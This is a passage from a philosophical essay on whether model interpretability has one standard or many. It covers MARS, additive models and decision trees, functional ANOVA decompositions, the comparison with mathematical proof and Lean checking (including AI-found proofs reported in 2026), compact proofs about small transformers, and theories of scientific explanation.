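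MARS replaces the sudden step with a hinge. The function (*a* − 40)₊ is zero until *a* reaches 40 and then rises by one for every unit of *a*. Its mirror image, (40 − *a*)₊, falls to zero at 40 and stays there. The point where a hinge bends is its knot. Training starts from a constant, and at each step the algorithm tries multiplying every term in the model by every possible pair of mirrored hinges, then adds the pair of products that reduces the error most. Unlike a tree, the model also keeps the term that was multiplied, so it can contain terms for single inputs alongside products. No input may occur twice in the same product. The algorithm deliberately lets the model grow too large and then deletes terms one at a time.

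The result might be

*f* = 100 + 2(*a* − 40)₊ − (*a* − 60)₊ + 7(*a* − 40)₊(*b* − 2)₊.

Raising *b* from 2 to 3 adds nothing at *a* = 30 and 70 at *a* = 50, just as in the tree. At *a* = 45 it adds 35, because the effect of *b* grows gradually with *a*, whereas in the tree it already adds 70.

A formula with thirty such terms would be hard to understand. Friedman therefore groups the terms that involve the same inputs and calls the result the ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance in statistics. Here the two terms in *a* alone combine into one curve, which is flat up to 40, rises by 2 per unit until 60, and rises by 1 per unit after that. The last term is a surface over *a* and *b*. A person can now see that *b* matters only together with *a*, and can plot the curve and the surface. If the developers limit products to two inputs, every part of the model can be plotted. For larger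 products, Friedman suggests plotting two inputs at a time while holding the others at several fixed values, which gives only a rough picture.

According to Räz, people understand additive models and MARS in the same two steps. They first read off the model's parts from its form, then inspect them, usually by eye. The two kinds of model generalise linear models in different ways. Additive models allow almost any curve but no interactions, and they keep every input unless someone removes it. MARS allows interactions but builds them out of simple pieces, and it includes only the inputs that help prediction.

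### Does MARS contain two kinds of simplicity?

Something has to decide how many terms to delete. Friedman uses a score called generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error on new cases:

GCV = (average squared error on the training data) / (1 − *C*/*N*)².

*N* is the number of training cases and *C* is the model's complexity, which is the number of fitted coefficients plus *d* for each term other than the constant. The formula adds *d* because the algorithm used the data to choose the knots as well as the coefficients. The example has four coefficients and three terms besides the constant, so with *d* = 3 its complexity is 4 + 9 = 13. With 100 training cases, the formula multiplies the model's average error by 1.32. Without the adjustment for knots, the factor would be 1.09.

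Räz takes this sum as the clearest sign that the two paradigms do not merge. Using many inputs makes a model less simple as a linear model, and making many splits makes it less simple as a tree. The score adds the two, and Räz holds that no theory justifies any particular relative weight, so the choice is pragmatic. He sees MARS as a family of models that range from more tree-like to more linear, and the simplicity its users want as "literally a sum" of two different things.

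I think this reads too much into the formula, at least as Friedman gives it. Neither penalty depends on the number of inputs, so ten hinges in one input are penalised as much as one hinge in each of ten inputs. The two penalties also rise together, because each additional term normally adds one coefficient and one knot penalty, so the complexity is 1 + (1 + *d*) × (number of terms). Raising *d* makes the model smaller and smoother overall, and does not trade one kind of simplicity for another. The purpose of the knot penalty is also statistical. For additive models, Friedman refers to an argument for setting *d* to 2, based on how much a single knot is expected to reduce the training error. For MARS in general, his simulations favoured values between 2 and 4, and accuracy hardly changed within that range.

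Another MARS setting, the limit on how many inputs a product may contain, supports Räz's case better. With a limit of one, MARS produces an additive model, a sum of bent lines that people can understand one at a time. With a higher limit, it can produce models in which one input determines whether another has any effect, as in a tree. Developers who set this limit do have to choose between forms that people understand differently.

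### Four dimensions and no single degree

Räz uses the four kinds of model to identify four dimensions along which interpretability varies. A model becomes harder to grasp as it takes more inputs, as it gets larger, as the curves for single inputs become less regular, and as interactions involve more inputs or take more complicated forms.

Caruana and colleagues' second case, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days, illustrates the first of these. Their additive model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Nobody would study thousands of plots, so they presented three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. The model had the same form as the one in the pneumonia case, but it now gave people only local understanding, without the global understanding that made the pneumonia case attractive. Caruana and colleagues still say that people can fully understand the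 model at both levels, which is hard to believe of the global level.

The dimensions overlap. A tree with three questions is easy to grasp even if the data contain a thousand inputs, because a person can ignore the other 997. Räz accepts this and adds that the same holds for linear models in which most weights are zero. The number of inputs therefore seems to matter mainly through how many of them the model uses, which is part of the model's size.

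Räz argues against combining the four into one degree of interpretability because they trade off against each other in complicated ways. For example, a tree with six yes-or-no questions in a row, each about a different input, contains an interaction among six inputs, yet most people could follow it easily because each step is simple. This counts against a rule that interpretability ends where interactions involve more than two inputs, even though nobody can plot such interactions. It is also not obvious whether an additive model with very irregular curves and no interactions is easier to grasp than a MARS model with several interactions made of straight pieces, and the question may have no answer.

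Interpretability could have several dimensions and still have a single overall degree. The price of a flat depends on its size, location and condition, but it is one number because buyers and sellers settle how much each is worth relative to the others. Räz's argument therefore also needs the claim that nothing settles how to weigh, say, an extra interaction against a more irregular curve. His examples make that claim plausible but don't establish it, and he says only that a single degree may be hard or even impossible to obtain. Formal rankings of models and experiments with users are both attempts to find such a weighting. Some models can be compared without one. For example, 20 + 2*a* is easier to grasp than 20 + 2*a* + 5*b* because it is simpler in some respects and more complicated in none.

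Räz thinks the variety is harmless. He compares it to mathematics, where people prove theorems by different methods and can still check each proof. He also thinks it makes a traditional definition of interpretability unlikely, because such a definition would need a single scale of interpretability and a principled threshold above which a model counts as interpretable.

### Is the difference only in the notation?

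Anyone can write a tree as an equation. Räz does so, and Friedman's derivation of MARS starts from the same step. If I(…) stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't, the example tree is

*f* = 100·I(*a* ≤ 40) + 150·I(*a* > 40 and *b* ≤ 2) + 220·I(*a* > 40 and *b* > 2),

or, more briefly,

*f* = 100 + 50·I(*a* > 40) + 70·I(*a* > 40)·I(*b* > 2).

The short version is easy to read. It starts from 100, adds 50 if *a* is over 40, and adds another 70 if *b* is also over 2. A person who reads the tree this way understands it through the form of an equation, which is how people were supposed to understand linear models. A monist could say that people understand both models in the same way, by reading a short formula, and that only the terms in the formula differ.

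This is a serious objection, because functional interpretability is about the predictor function, and the same function can be written in many notations. If the two paradigms are two notations, they do not divide functions into two kinds. Räz himself says that the interpretability of trees is closely tied to how people represent them.

Still, part of the difference comes from the functions themselves. In the tree, *b* has different effects at *a* = 30 and *a* = 50 in any notation, so nobody can infer the whole function from its behaviour near one point. Also, a function that is short in one notation can be long in another. The points where 20 + 2*a* + 5*b* takes a given value lie on a slanting line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of rectangles. As Friedman explains, a good approximation takes a great many regions. Someone trying to understand that function from a tree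 would be much worse off than someone who had the equation.

A tree can also make a simple function look complicated. Suppose that a tree splits on *a* at 40 and then splits both halves on *b* at 2, with predictions of 100 and 130 on one side and 150 and 180 on the other. The function is additive, since passing the cut on *a* always adds 50 and passing the cut on *b* always adds 30. But the drawing shows two separate splits on *b*, and a person has to compare the differences to notice that they match. With twenty regions, hardly anyone would notice. Friedman complains that one cannot tell from a tree whether the function is close to additive or full of interactions.

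So people may understand a single function best by using both the tree, to find the prediction for a case, and the equation, to see how the inputs affect predictions. This supports pluralism about the means of understanding. It gives little support to the stronger claim that "interpretable" means something different for each model class, because the tree and the equation represent the same function.

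### How much does an input contribute?

Rewriting a function causes more trouble when people want to know what each input contributes. Let *A* be 1 if *a* is over 40 and *B* be 1 if *b* is over 2, with both 0 otherwise. The example tree is then 100 + 50*A* + 70*AB*, and *b* seems to contribute nothing on its own. But the same tree is also

82.5 + 85*A* + 35*B* + 70(*A* − ½)(*B* − ½).

The new equation gives the same four predictions, so both equations are correct, but *b* now has a "main effect" (a contribution of its own) of 35.

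Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show how general the problem is in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Their first example has two inputs that can only be 0 or 1. The functions AND (1 if both inputs are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is) look like different kinds of interaction. However, AND is half the sum of the inputs minus half of XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1), and OR is half the sum plus half of XOR. A model with an AND term and a model with an OR term can therefore compute the same function if their main effects also differ. The same is true of numerical inputs. The expression *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₁*X*₂ appears to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (*X*₁ + 1)(*X*₂ + 1) − 1, which looks like a pure interaction.

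Lengerich and colleagues address this by counting as interaction only what the main effects cannot account for. For two inputs, their algorithm takes the interaction as a table, moves the average of each row and column into the main effects, and repeats this until every average is zero, without changing the model's predictions. When they applied it to additive models with interactions that they had trained on several datasets, the effects before and after differed widely, and some of the new effects contradicted the old ones. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a similar procedure to apply to ensembles of many trees before plotting their effects.

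The result is unique, but it depends on which cases go into the averages. Suppose *a* and *b* vary independently in the example. The main effect of *b* is then 35 if half of all cases have *a* over 40, but 7 if only one in ten does, even though the tree is the same. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the correct choice is the true distribution of the data, which developers can only estimate. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes two versions of this decomposition, standard and generalised, which rest on different assumptions and each give a unique answer. It also notes that the difficulty arises only where there are interactions.

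Räz's account of purely additive models therefore holds, because their curves can only shift up or down by a constant, and Caruana and colleagues prevent even that by making each curve average zero over the training data. His account of MARS needs more care. In Friedman's grouping, the product 7(*a* − 40)₊(*b* − 2)₊ is a pure interaction and *b* has no main effect. Under the stricter definition *b* usually has one, although both decompositions are called ANOVA. Anyone who reports what an input contributes to such a model has to state the convention and the population. That brings in facts about the world, which functional interpretability was meant to leave out.

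People can avoid the problem by not dividing the credit. Friedman recommends adding the curves for *a* and *b* to the surface for the pair and plotting the total. In a model with only those two inputs, the total is the same under every convention, apart from a constant. Someone who studies the plot can work out every prediction without deciding how much of it is due to *b*.

### When a simple formula misleads

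The weights of a linear model have a similar weakness because they depend on units. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido, 2023) describes a hypothetical rule that diagnoses cancer if 0.3 × (tumour size in square millimetres) + 0.4 × (a measure of shape) + 0.5 × (percentage growth since the last test) is more than 10. Growth seems to count for more than size, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. But if doctors measure the tumour in square centimetres, the weight on size becomes 30 and size seems to count for far more, even though every patient's diagnosis stays the same. A tree doesn't have this problem, since changing the units changes only the number at which it splits.

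This makes Räz's second property, that weights correspond to the strength of inputs, less useful than it sounds. A weight reliably indicates the effect of one more unit of its input, but it cannot be compared with the weight of an input measured in a different unit. Huber and colleagues go further, doubting that a sum of size, shape and growth means anything to a doctor and rejecting the common claim that linear models are always interpretable. They add that weights become confusing when inputs correlate, even if the units match. Their objection about meaning concerns what the model can teach someone about cancer, which Räz leaves aside. A person could understand the function perfectly, predict every diagnosis it gives, and still have good reason not to let a surgeon act on it.

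A linear model can also mislead when the true relation is curved. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, tested this with real medical records of 14,407 people and an invented outcome that depended on only two inputs, age and body mass index. The risk rose steadily with age. Its relation to body mass index was a mixture of a straight line and a U-shaped curve, which they varied in eleven steps from all line to all curve. They trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees on each version, and used SHAP values to measure how much weight each model put on inputs that did not affect the outcome.

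With little or no curvature, the logistic regression was more accurate than the boosted trees. But even moderate curvature led it to use irrelevant inputs. Some of these had curved relationships with age and body mass index, so the model could combine them to roughly approximate the U shape, which slightly improved its accuracy. The boosted trees relied only on age and body mass index in all eleven versions. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that trees can be more interpretable than linear models, even when the two are equally accurate.

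Lundberg and colleagues use "interpretable" here to describe the model's connection to the data. A reader of the linear model might wrongly conclude that the irrelevant inputs affect the outcome, which is a real danger for anyone who uses models to learn about disease. But the reader could easily see that the model uses those inputs. The boosted model could contain up to 1,000 trees, too many for anyone to take in at once, and they needed an added technique to find out what it relied on. In Räz's sense, the linear model remains easier to grasp.

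The experiment also left out an obvious alternative, a generalised additive model. The invented risk score was the sum of a line for age and a curve for body mass index, so such a model could have matched it exactly with two plots.

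## Is interpretability like proof in mathematics, with many methods and one standard?

Räz answers the charge that "interpretability" is ill-defined by comparing it to mathematical proof. Different propositions may need different methods of proof, but it is comparatively easy to check whether a given proof is acceptable and why, and the criteria for checking are clear. Similarly, people need different means to grasp different kinds of model, and each of these means is clear once identified. Räz adds that nobody yet has such means for many models. But the lack of a way to grasp a large neural network doesn't make "interpretable" ill-defined, just as open conjectures don't make "proof" ill-defined.

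Proof has many methods but one standard, and "proved" means the same thing in geometry as in number theory. If interpretability works like that, only the means of understanding vary between model classes. The analogy therefore counts against the stronger claim that "interpretable" means something different for each class, a consequence Räz does not discuss.

### Two proofs of one fact

The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3². One proof uses induction, which means showing that the first case holds and that each case leads to the next. The first case is 1 = 1². Suppose the claim holds for some number *k*, so that 1 + 3 + … + (2*k* − 1) = *k*². The next odd number is 2*k* + 1, and adding it gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1, which equals (*k* + 1)². So the claim holds for *k* + 1 too, and therefore for every *n*.

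The other proof is a picture. It starts with one dot. Three more dots around its top right corner make a two by two square, and five more along the top and right side make a three by three square. Enlarging a *k* by *k* square to the next size takes *k* dots along the top, *k* down the right side and one in the corner, which is 2*k* + 1 dots. Each new border therefore adds the next odd number, so the first *n* odd numbers fill an *n* by *n* square.

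A reader can check either proof in a minute. But the induction requires knowing the answer in advance, and it may convince a reader without showing what odd numbers have to do with squares, which the picture makes obvious.

In Räz's analogy different propositions need different methods, whereas here one proposition has two methods of proof. This is closer to reading one function both as a tree and as an equation, and it raises the same doubt about how different the two are. The algebraic step from *k*² to (*k* + 1)² corresponds to adding the border of dots, so one could call the picture an induction drawn with dots. In a third proof, which is more clearly different, we write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. The 1 stands above 2*n* − 1, the 3 above 2*n* − 3, and so on, so each pair adds up to 2*n*. There are *n* pairs, so twice the sum is 2*n*², and the sum is *n*².

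### What a proof checker checks

All three proofs meet the same standard, which is that every step follows from axioms or earlier results by accepted rules. Mathematicians usually check this by reading the proof, which can be hard. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Thomas Hales turned to computer checking to convince the world of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Peter Scholze wanted a computer check to convince himself of one of his results. So when Räz calls checking a proof "comparatively easy," he probably means easier than finding it.

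Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check each step. The choice of method doesn't affect whether a proof passes. Lean will accept the induction, the pairing proof and, once someone has translated its dots into symbols, the picture. Mathematicians disagree a little about the rules, since some reject certain proofs by contradiction, but they can say exactly which rules they reject.

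A formal proof is usually much longer than the version people read. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, and according to the blog post it is probably very large for theoretical computer science. A formal proof can therefore pass the check and be nearly unreadable, even if its main idea would fit on a page.

### Who takes the test?

An equivalent of Lean for interpretability would have to decide whether someone understands a model, whatever the model's class. One candidate test is prediction, in which a person studies the model and then says, without running it, what it will output for new inputs. Another is intervention, in which an examiner changes something and asks the person what will happen. In the pneumonia model, for example, the examiner could delete the asthma term and ask which patients' risks will change, and by how much.

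Both tests apply to linear models and trees, so they are serious candidates for a single standard. But Lean's check of a proof gives the same result whoever reads the proof, whereas these tests depend on the person taking them. One person can pass and another fail on the same model, and the result also depends on how much time they had and whether they could use paper.

The tests also give a score, which depends on the cases the examiner picks. Take the tree from earlier, which predicts 100 when *a* is at most 40, and otherwise 150 or 220 depending on *b*. If only one case in ten has *a* above 40, someone who thinks the tree always predicts 100 will score 90% despite missing both splits. Proofs don't have this problem, because a proof must cover every case.

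Intervention raises another difficulty, because changing a model's inputs tests whether someone grasps the predictor function, while changing its parts tests whether they know its inner workings, which Räz mostly leaves aside. Someone could know very well how a network responds to its inputs and still not know what would happen if an engineer removed one unit.

Someone who likes the analogy could settle all of this by convention, specifying the user, the time limit and the cases. The resulting standard would be as clear as Räz wants. But a hospital and a bank would need different conventions, whereas number theorists and geometers share nearly all of theirs.

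### Proofs that explain

The dots and the algebra differ in how well they explain the theorem, which Lean does not check. Many philosophers distinguish proofs that only establish a theorem from proofs that also explain why it is true. Grasping a model seems more like having an explanation, since anyone with a laptop can establish a network's outputs by running it, without grasping the function. A mathematician told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. This fairly describes someone who can rebuild a linear model from a few numbers.

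But if explanation is the better parallel, the pluralist loses the clear common standard that made the analogy attractive, because philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory.

Steiner (1978), in *Mathematical Explanation*, proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that replacing that thing with a related one produces a related theorem. The dot proof does well by this standard. Dots arranged in triangles have borders of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and dots arranged in pentagons have borders of 1, 4, 7 and so on, so the same kind of drawing gives the sum of each sequence. Philip Kitcher thought that explanation consists in unification, with the best explanations deriving a great many results from a few argument patterns. Induction might do better by that measure, since it proves thousands of theorems, but Kitcher also required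 patterns to be stringent, and "use induction" is a loose one.

Lange (2009) argued in *Why Proofs by Mathematical Induction Are Generally Not Explanatory* that an inductive proof could start in the middle. To prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n², for example, one can check that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, then work upwards by adding odd numbers and downwards by subtracting them. If the usual induction explains the theorem, the case of one odd number helps explain the case of five. If the version that starts from five is equally explanatory, the case of five also helps explain the case of one, and Lange denies that explanations can run in a circle. One possible reply is that starting from 1 is special because the counting numbers start there.

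Lange later argued that a proof explains a theorem if it traces the theorem's striking feature, such as a symmetry, back to a similar feature in the set-up. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is, strikingly, always a square, and the dot proof arranges the dots in squares from the start. Explanation then depends partly on what people notice, much as a model's opacity depends on who is trying to understand it.

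Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tested two of these theories on proofs from mathematical practice. In *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (2005), they argued that Steiner's account fails for a proof about the convergence of infinite series that mathematicians had regarded as explanatory. They later tested Kitcher's account on the work of the geometer Gregory Brumfiel, who studied number systems that share the algebra of the real numbers. A single powerful principle carries theorems about the real numbers over to all these systems. It unifies a great deal, but Brumfiel avoided it in favour of proofs that work directly in every system. Hafner and Mancosu concluded that philosophers should look at many more cases before settling on a general theory.

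There are monists and pluralists about mathematical explanation too, so the comparison with mathematics cannot by itself settle the dispute about models. It does give pluralists some support, because mathematicians often compare explanations without an agreed theory of explanation.

### Why prove a theorem again?

Proofs do more than establish theorems, so mathematicians have reasons to want several proofs of the same one. *Why Do Mathematicians Re-Prove Theorems?* (Dawson 2006) lists some of these reasons. A new proof may fill a gap in an earlier one or do without a doubtful assumption. It may also be simpler, extend to a more general result, show what a new method can do, or avoid tools foreign to the subject, such as calculus in a proof about whole numbers. Several independent proofs also make a theorem more secure, as independent experiments do for a measurement.

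Mathematicians do this even when the first proof is very good. After Hao Huang proved the Sensitivity Conjecture, which concerns the complexity of yes-or-no functions, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that it was hard to imagine that even God knew a simpler proof. Donald Knuth soon posted his own variant, as Aaronson reported in *Links, proofs, talks, jokes*.

Some of Dawson's reasons concern certainty, and these apply poorly to models. Nobody needs a second way of understanding a loan model to be sure what it predicts, because they can run it. His reasons about simplicity and reach apply well, and they explain why a bank may want the same model as both a tree and an equation.

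### Checked first, understood later

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI models produced many proofs that Lean had checked before any mathematician understood them. In August, for example, an OpenAI model proved a theorem about quantum computing that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it.

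On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture states that even when 99% of a set of simple equations can be satisfied, finding a solution that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody expects a fast method. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule out using it.

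Moshkovitz then studied the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. Within about three weeks, Moshkovitz was presenting a "mental map" of the proof in talks, organised around one new idea, a way of encoding information together with a test that tolerates noise. Moshkovitz also pointed out ingredients that might be useful elsewhere. The Lean certificate contained no such explanation, and the talks did not affect its validity.

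Lean also checked the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis before outside experts had examined it. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true, takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found the refutation on 16 October, and Lean confirmed it the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Because a Lean check covers only the formalised statement, it does not confirm the paper's stronger bound.

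The Lean check already shows that the hypothesis is false, so a simpler proof would now be welcome for the reasons on Dawson's list other than certainty. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, The News reported in *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

In November the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean checked the final theorems. According to the company's documentation,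 a human reader must still confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture. Aaronson's post "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) reported that human experts had read and understood the proof. Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture, considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. So whether a proof is understood can vary from person to person, but whether it is correct does not.

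These cases count against Räz's analogy as it stands. The clear criteria are for checking a proof, whereas interpretability concerns understanding, and the two can happen weeks apart. But the cases also give hope for explanation, because Moshkovitz found a readable account of a proof that had looked hopeless when it was released. Neural networks may be harder to explain, since a trained network need not contain a complete chain of reasons, as a proof must.

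### When understanding shortens a proof

Some research on neural networks measures how far understanding a network helps in proving facts about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks differed only in their random starting points and were right 99.92% of the time on average. For each network, Gross and colleagues tried to prove that it was right on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

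Each proof combines a calculation that turns the network's parameters into a number with an argument that, for every network of this design, the number cannot exceed the true accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so a proof's length is measured by counting the calculation's operations. A good proof is short and gives a number close to the truth. It is easy to meet only one of these conditions. Stating that the accuracy is at least zero takes no calculation, while running the network on all 16.8 million lists gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

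To do better, they looked inside the networks. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and then copy the number with the most weight. From any list, one can make simpler lists that keep its largest number and its last number and use at most one other number from the list. The networks' design guarantees that a network that is right on all of these simpler lists is also right on the original, so the proof has to check only the simpler lists.

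A still shorter proof uses the fact that a number's weight depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. The proof can then group all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst of them.

| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler lists | How the design splits into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
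| Group the smaller numbers as well | How the trained network weights and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is that the order of the list doesn't matter, the proof must assume that order does as much harm as possible. A bad explanation can therefore lead to a weak guarantee but never a false one. This means an explanation of a network can be checked in something like the way Lean checks a proof, regardless of whether a reader finds the explanation plausible.

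Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building such proofs. The shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network's behaviour unexplained. Proofs that relied on the same simplified account of the weights usually gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the account more closely. But even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

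The same idea works for simple models. Suppose a bank wants to prove that raising *b* never lowers a prediction. Without knowing the form of the model, it would have to compare every pair of inputs that differ only in *b*. For 20 + 2*a* + 5*b*, it only has to check that 5 is positive. For the example tree, it has to check that 220 is more than 150 and that *b* plays no part when *a* is 40 or less. Both proofs are short, but for different reasons, which correspond to Räz's two ways of grasping a function. This is the best case for his analogy, since the same measure, the length of the proof, applies to both models while the methods differ.

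Proof length measures something narrower than interpretability, though. It depends on the claim, so a model could have a short proof of its accuracy and only a very long one that it treats two groups of applicants alike. The method also gives no way to decide whether a 95% guarantee from 34 million operations is better than a 70% guarantee from 2 million, and no person can follow even 2 million operations. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

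Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, still consider compact proofs promising because the method takes account of many of the virtues that philosophers of science look for in explanations. They are pluralists about those virtues and define each one mathematically, which is close to what Räz hoped for. But they note that simplicity alone has several measures, such as the number of things an explanation posits and the length of its description, and that these may rank the same explanations differently.

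Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, applied compact proofs to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task for which researchers had published conflicting explanations. Those explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, though for only 45% of their networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. So compact proofs can separate a better explanation from a worse one, although the time saved here was small.

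The main obstacle is noise. Every simplification of a network leaves small errors. The combined error is usually small too, but a proof that doesn't establish why has to allow for the errors adding up as badly as possible. In one of Gross and colleagues' proofs, bounding these errors more crudely cut the guaranteed accuracy from 63% to about 0.0003%, though the networks were in fact almost always right. The researchers suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of seeking worst-case guarantees, which would make the method more practical but give up the certainty that made proof an attractive model for interpretability.

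## Can one definition of interpretability cover every kind of model?

The length of a proof depends on the claim being proved, so it cannot determine whether a model as a whole is interpretable. A monist needs a definition that does, and that applies sensibly to linear models, decision trees and neural networks. Philosophers have based one such definition on theories of scientific explanation, and computer scientists have based others on abstract mathematics.

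### Interpretation as a better explanation

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that the debate about black boxes confuses explaining with interpreting. On their account, an explanation consists of the thing to explain, the facts that explain it, and a process that connects the two. They take four theories of that process from the philosophy of science and conclude that all four apply to neural networks.

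Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers, and when a hospital used it, it agreed with expert assessments on 90% of images across four categories. According to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 theory, an explanation is a sound deduction that uses at least one law. To explain in this way why the network called an image dense, one lists the pixel values, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category, then derives the answer "dense" by arithmetic. Hempel's later statistical theory is suited to explaining why the network is usually right, which the training procedure and the data make probable. The remaining two theories explain by tracing causes or by describing a mechanism, and both can use the network's units and the signals between them.

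Erasmus and colleagues use the term "indefeasibility thesis" for the claim that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing it explains less explainable. For example, if a magnet makes a steel ball roll across a table, one can explain the motion by citing the law that magnets attract such metals, or one can add friction, the starting distance and more detailed laws of force. The longer version is harder to follow, but it still explains the motion because it is also a deduction from laws.

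Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and understanding also depends on the person. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as an activity in which people take an explanation that is hard to understand and produce one that is easier. Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation.

An interpretation can be *partial* or *total*. Suppose a computer derives a prediction in a million steps and someone finds a short derivation from the same premises. The short derivation is a partial interpretation because it changes only the process. Now suppose the explanation mentions an obscure variable *v*, and someone discovers that *v* measures how white the tissue looks on the X-ray. Replacing *v* throughout is a total interpretation because the thing being explained also becomes a claim about white tissue.

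The distinction between *global* and *local* explanations is relative. One explanation is local compared with another if it covers only some of the cases the other covers. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, "the output equals the input" is a local explanation that covers only positive numbers.

Finally, the new explanation can be *approximative*, as when a small tree roughly imitates a network, or *isomorphic*, meaning that it has the same structure in another form, as with the example tree and its equation. Erasmus and colleagues point out that someone who understands one form may not understand the other, just as someone can understand an English sentence but not its exact translation.

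The definition covers simple models, perhaps too easily. The explanation of a prediction from 20 + 2*a* + 5*b* is the equation and the two inputs, which most people understand at once. Erasmus and colleagues hold that such an explanation is trivially interpretable because it already gives rise to an understandable explanation, namely itself. The same is true of a small decision tree. But the definition leaves out how people manage to understand each model, which is what interested Räz.

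For neural networks, someone has to produce the more understandable explanation. A decision tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes, but the trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and small ones are less accurate. The definition gives little guidance on how small the tree must be, because "more understandable" is only a comparison. A tree with ten thousand questions is presumably easier to understand than a list of millions of weights, yet nobody would understand it. Taken literally, the definition makes a network interpretable as soon as someone offers an explanation slightly easier to understand than its weights.

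### Can a network be too complicated to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues left out Kitcher's well-known theory that explaining is unifying. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) argues that this theory makes the indefeasibility thesis false. Newton's laws are a good example of what Kitcher wanted, since a few stringent patterns cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network is stringent too, because its inputs can only be pixel values. But it covers only one kind of image, and explaining its output takes a premise for each of its many weights. Prasetya dismisses joining all the weights into a single premise as gerrymandering, and concludes that neural networks are not explainable in the unifying sense.

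The objection about coverage would also rule out a two-line loan model, which covers only loans. It also no longer fits today's language models, which answer questions on nearly every subject with one set of weights. The remaining criterion, the number of premises, does separate a large network from a small linear model. By that test, a decision tree with ten thousand questions would fail too.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a poorly unified set is a worse explanation but still an explanation. This works if any set that unifies to some extent will do, but a unificationist who accepts only derivations from the best set need not agree. They also argue that Kitcher's theory is a way of judging whole theories, so it applies to AI research rather than to a single network. Researchers do use the same few methods on very different systems.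 They analyse these systems in terms of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and they can approximate many networks with trees. That is a fair point about the science, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know why the network called her scan dense.

Both sides agree that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, not whether they are. So Erasmus and colleagues build their single definition of interpretation on several kinds of explanation, and they openly accept pluralism about explanation. But these may not be the right kinds. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* objects that philosophers developed theories of explanation mainly to describe concrete phenomena, whereas a trained model is a mathematical object.

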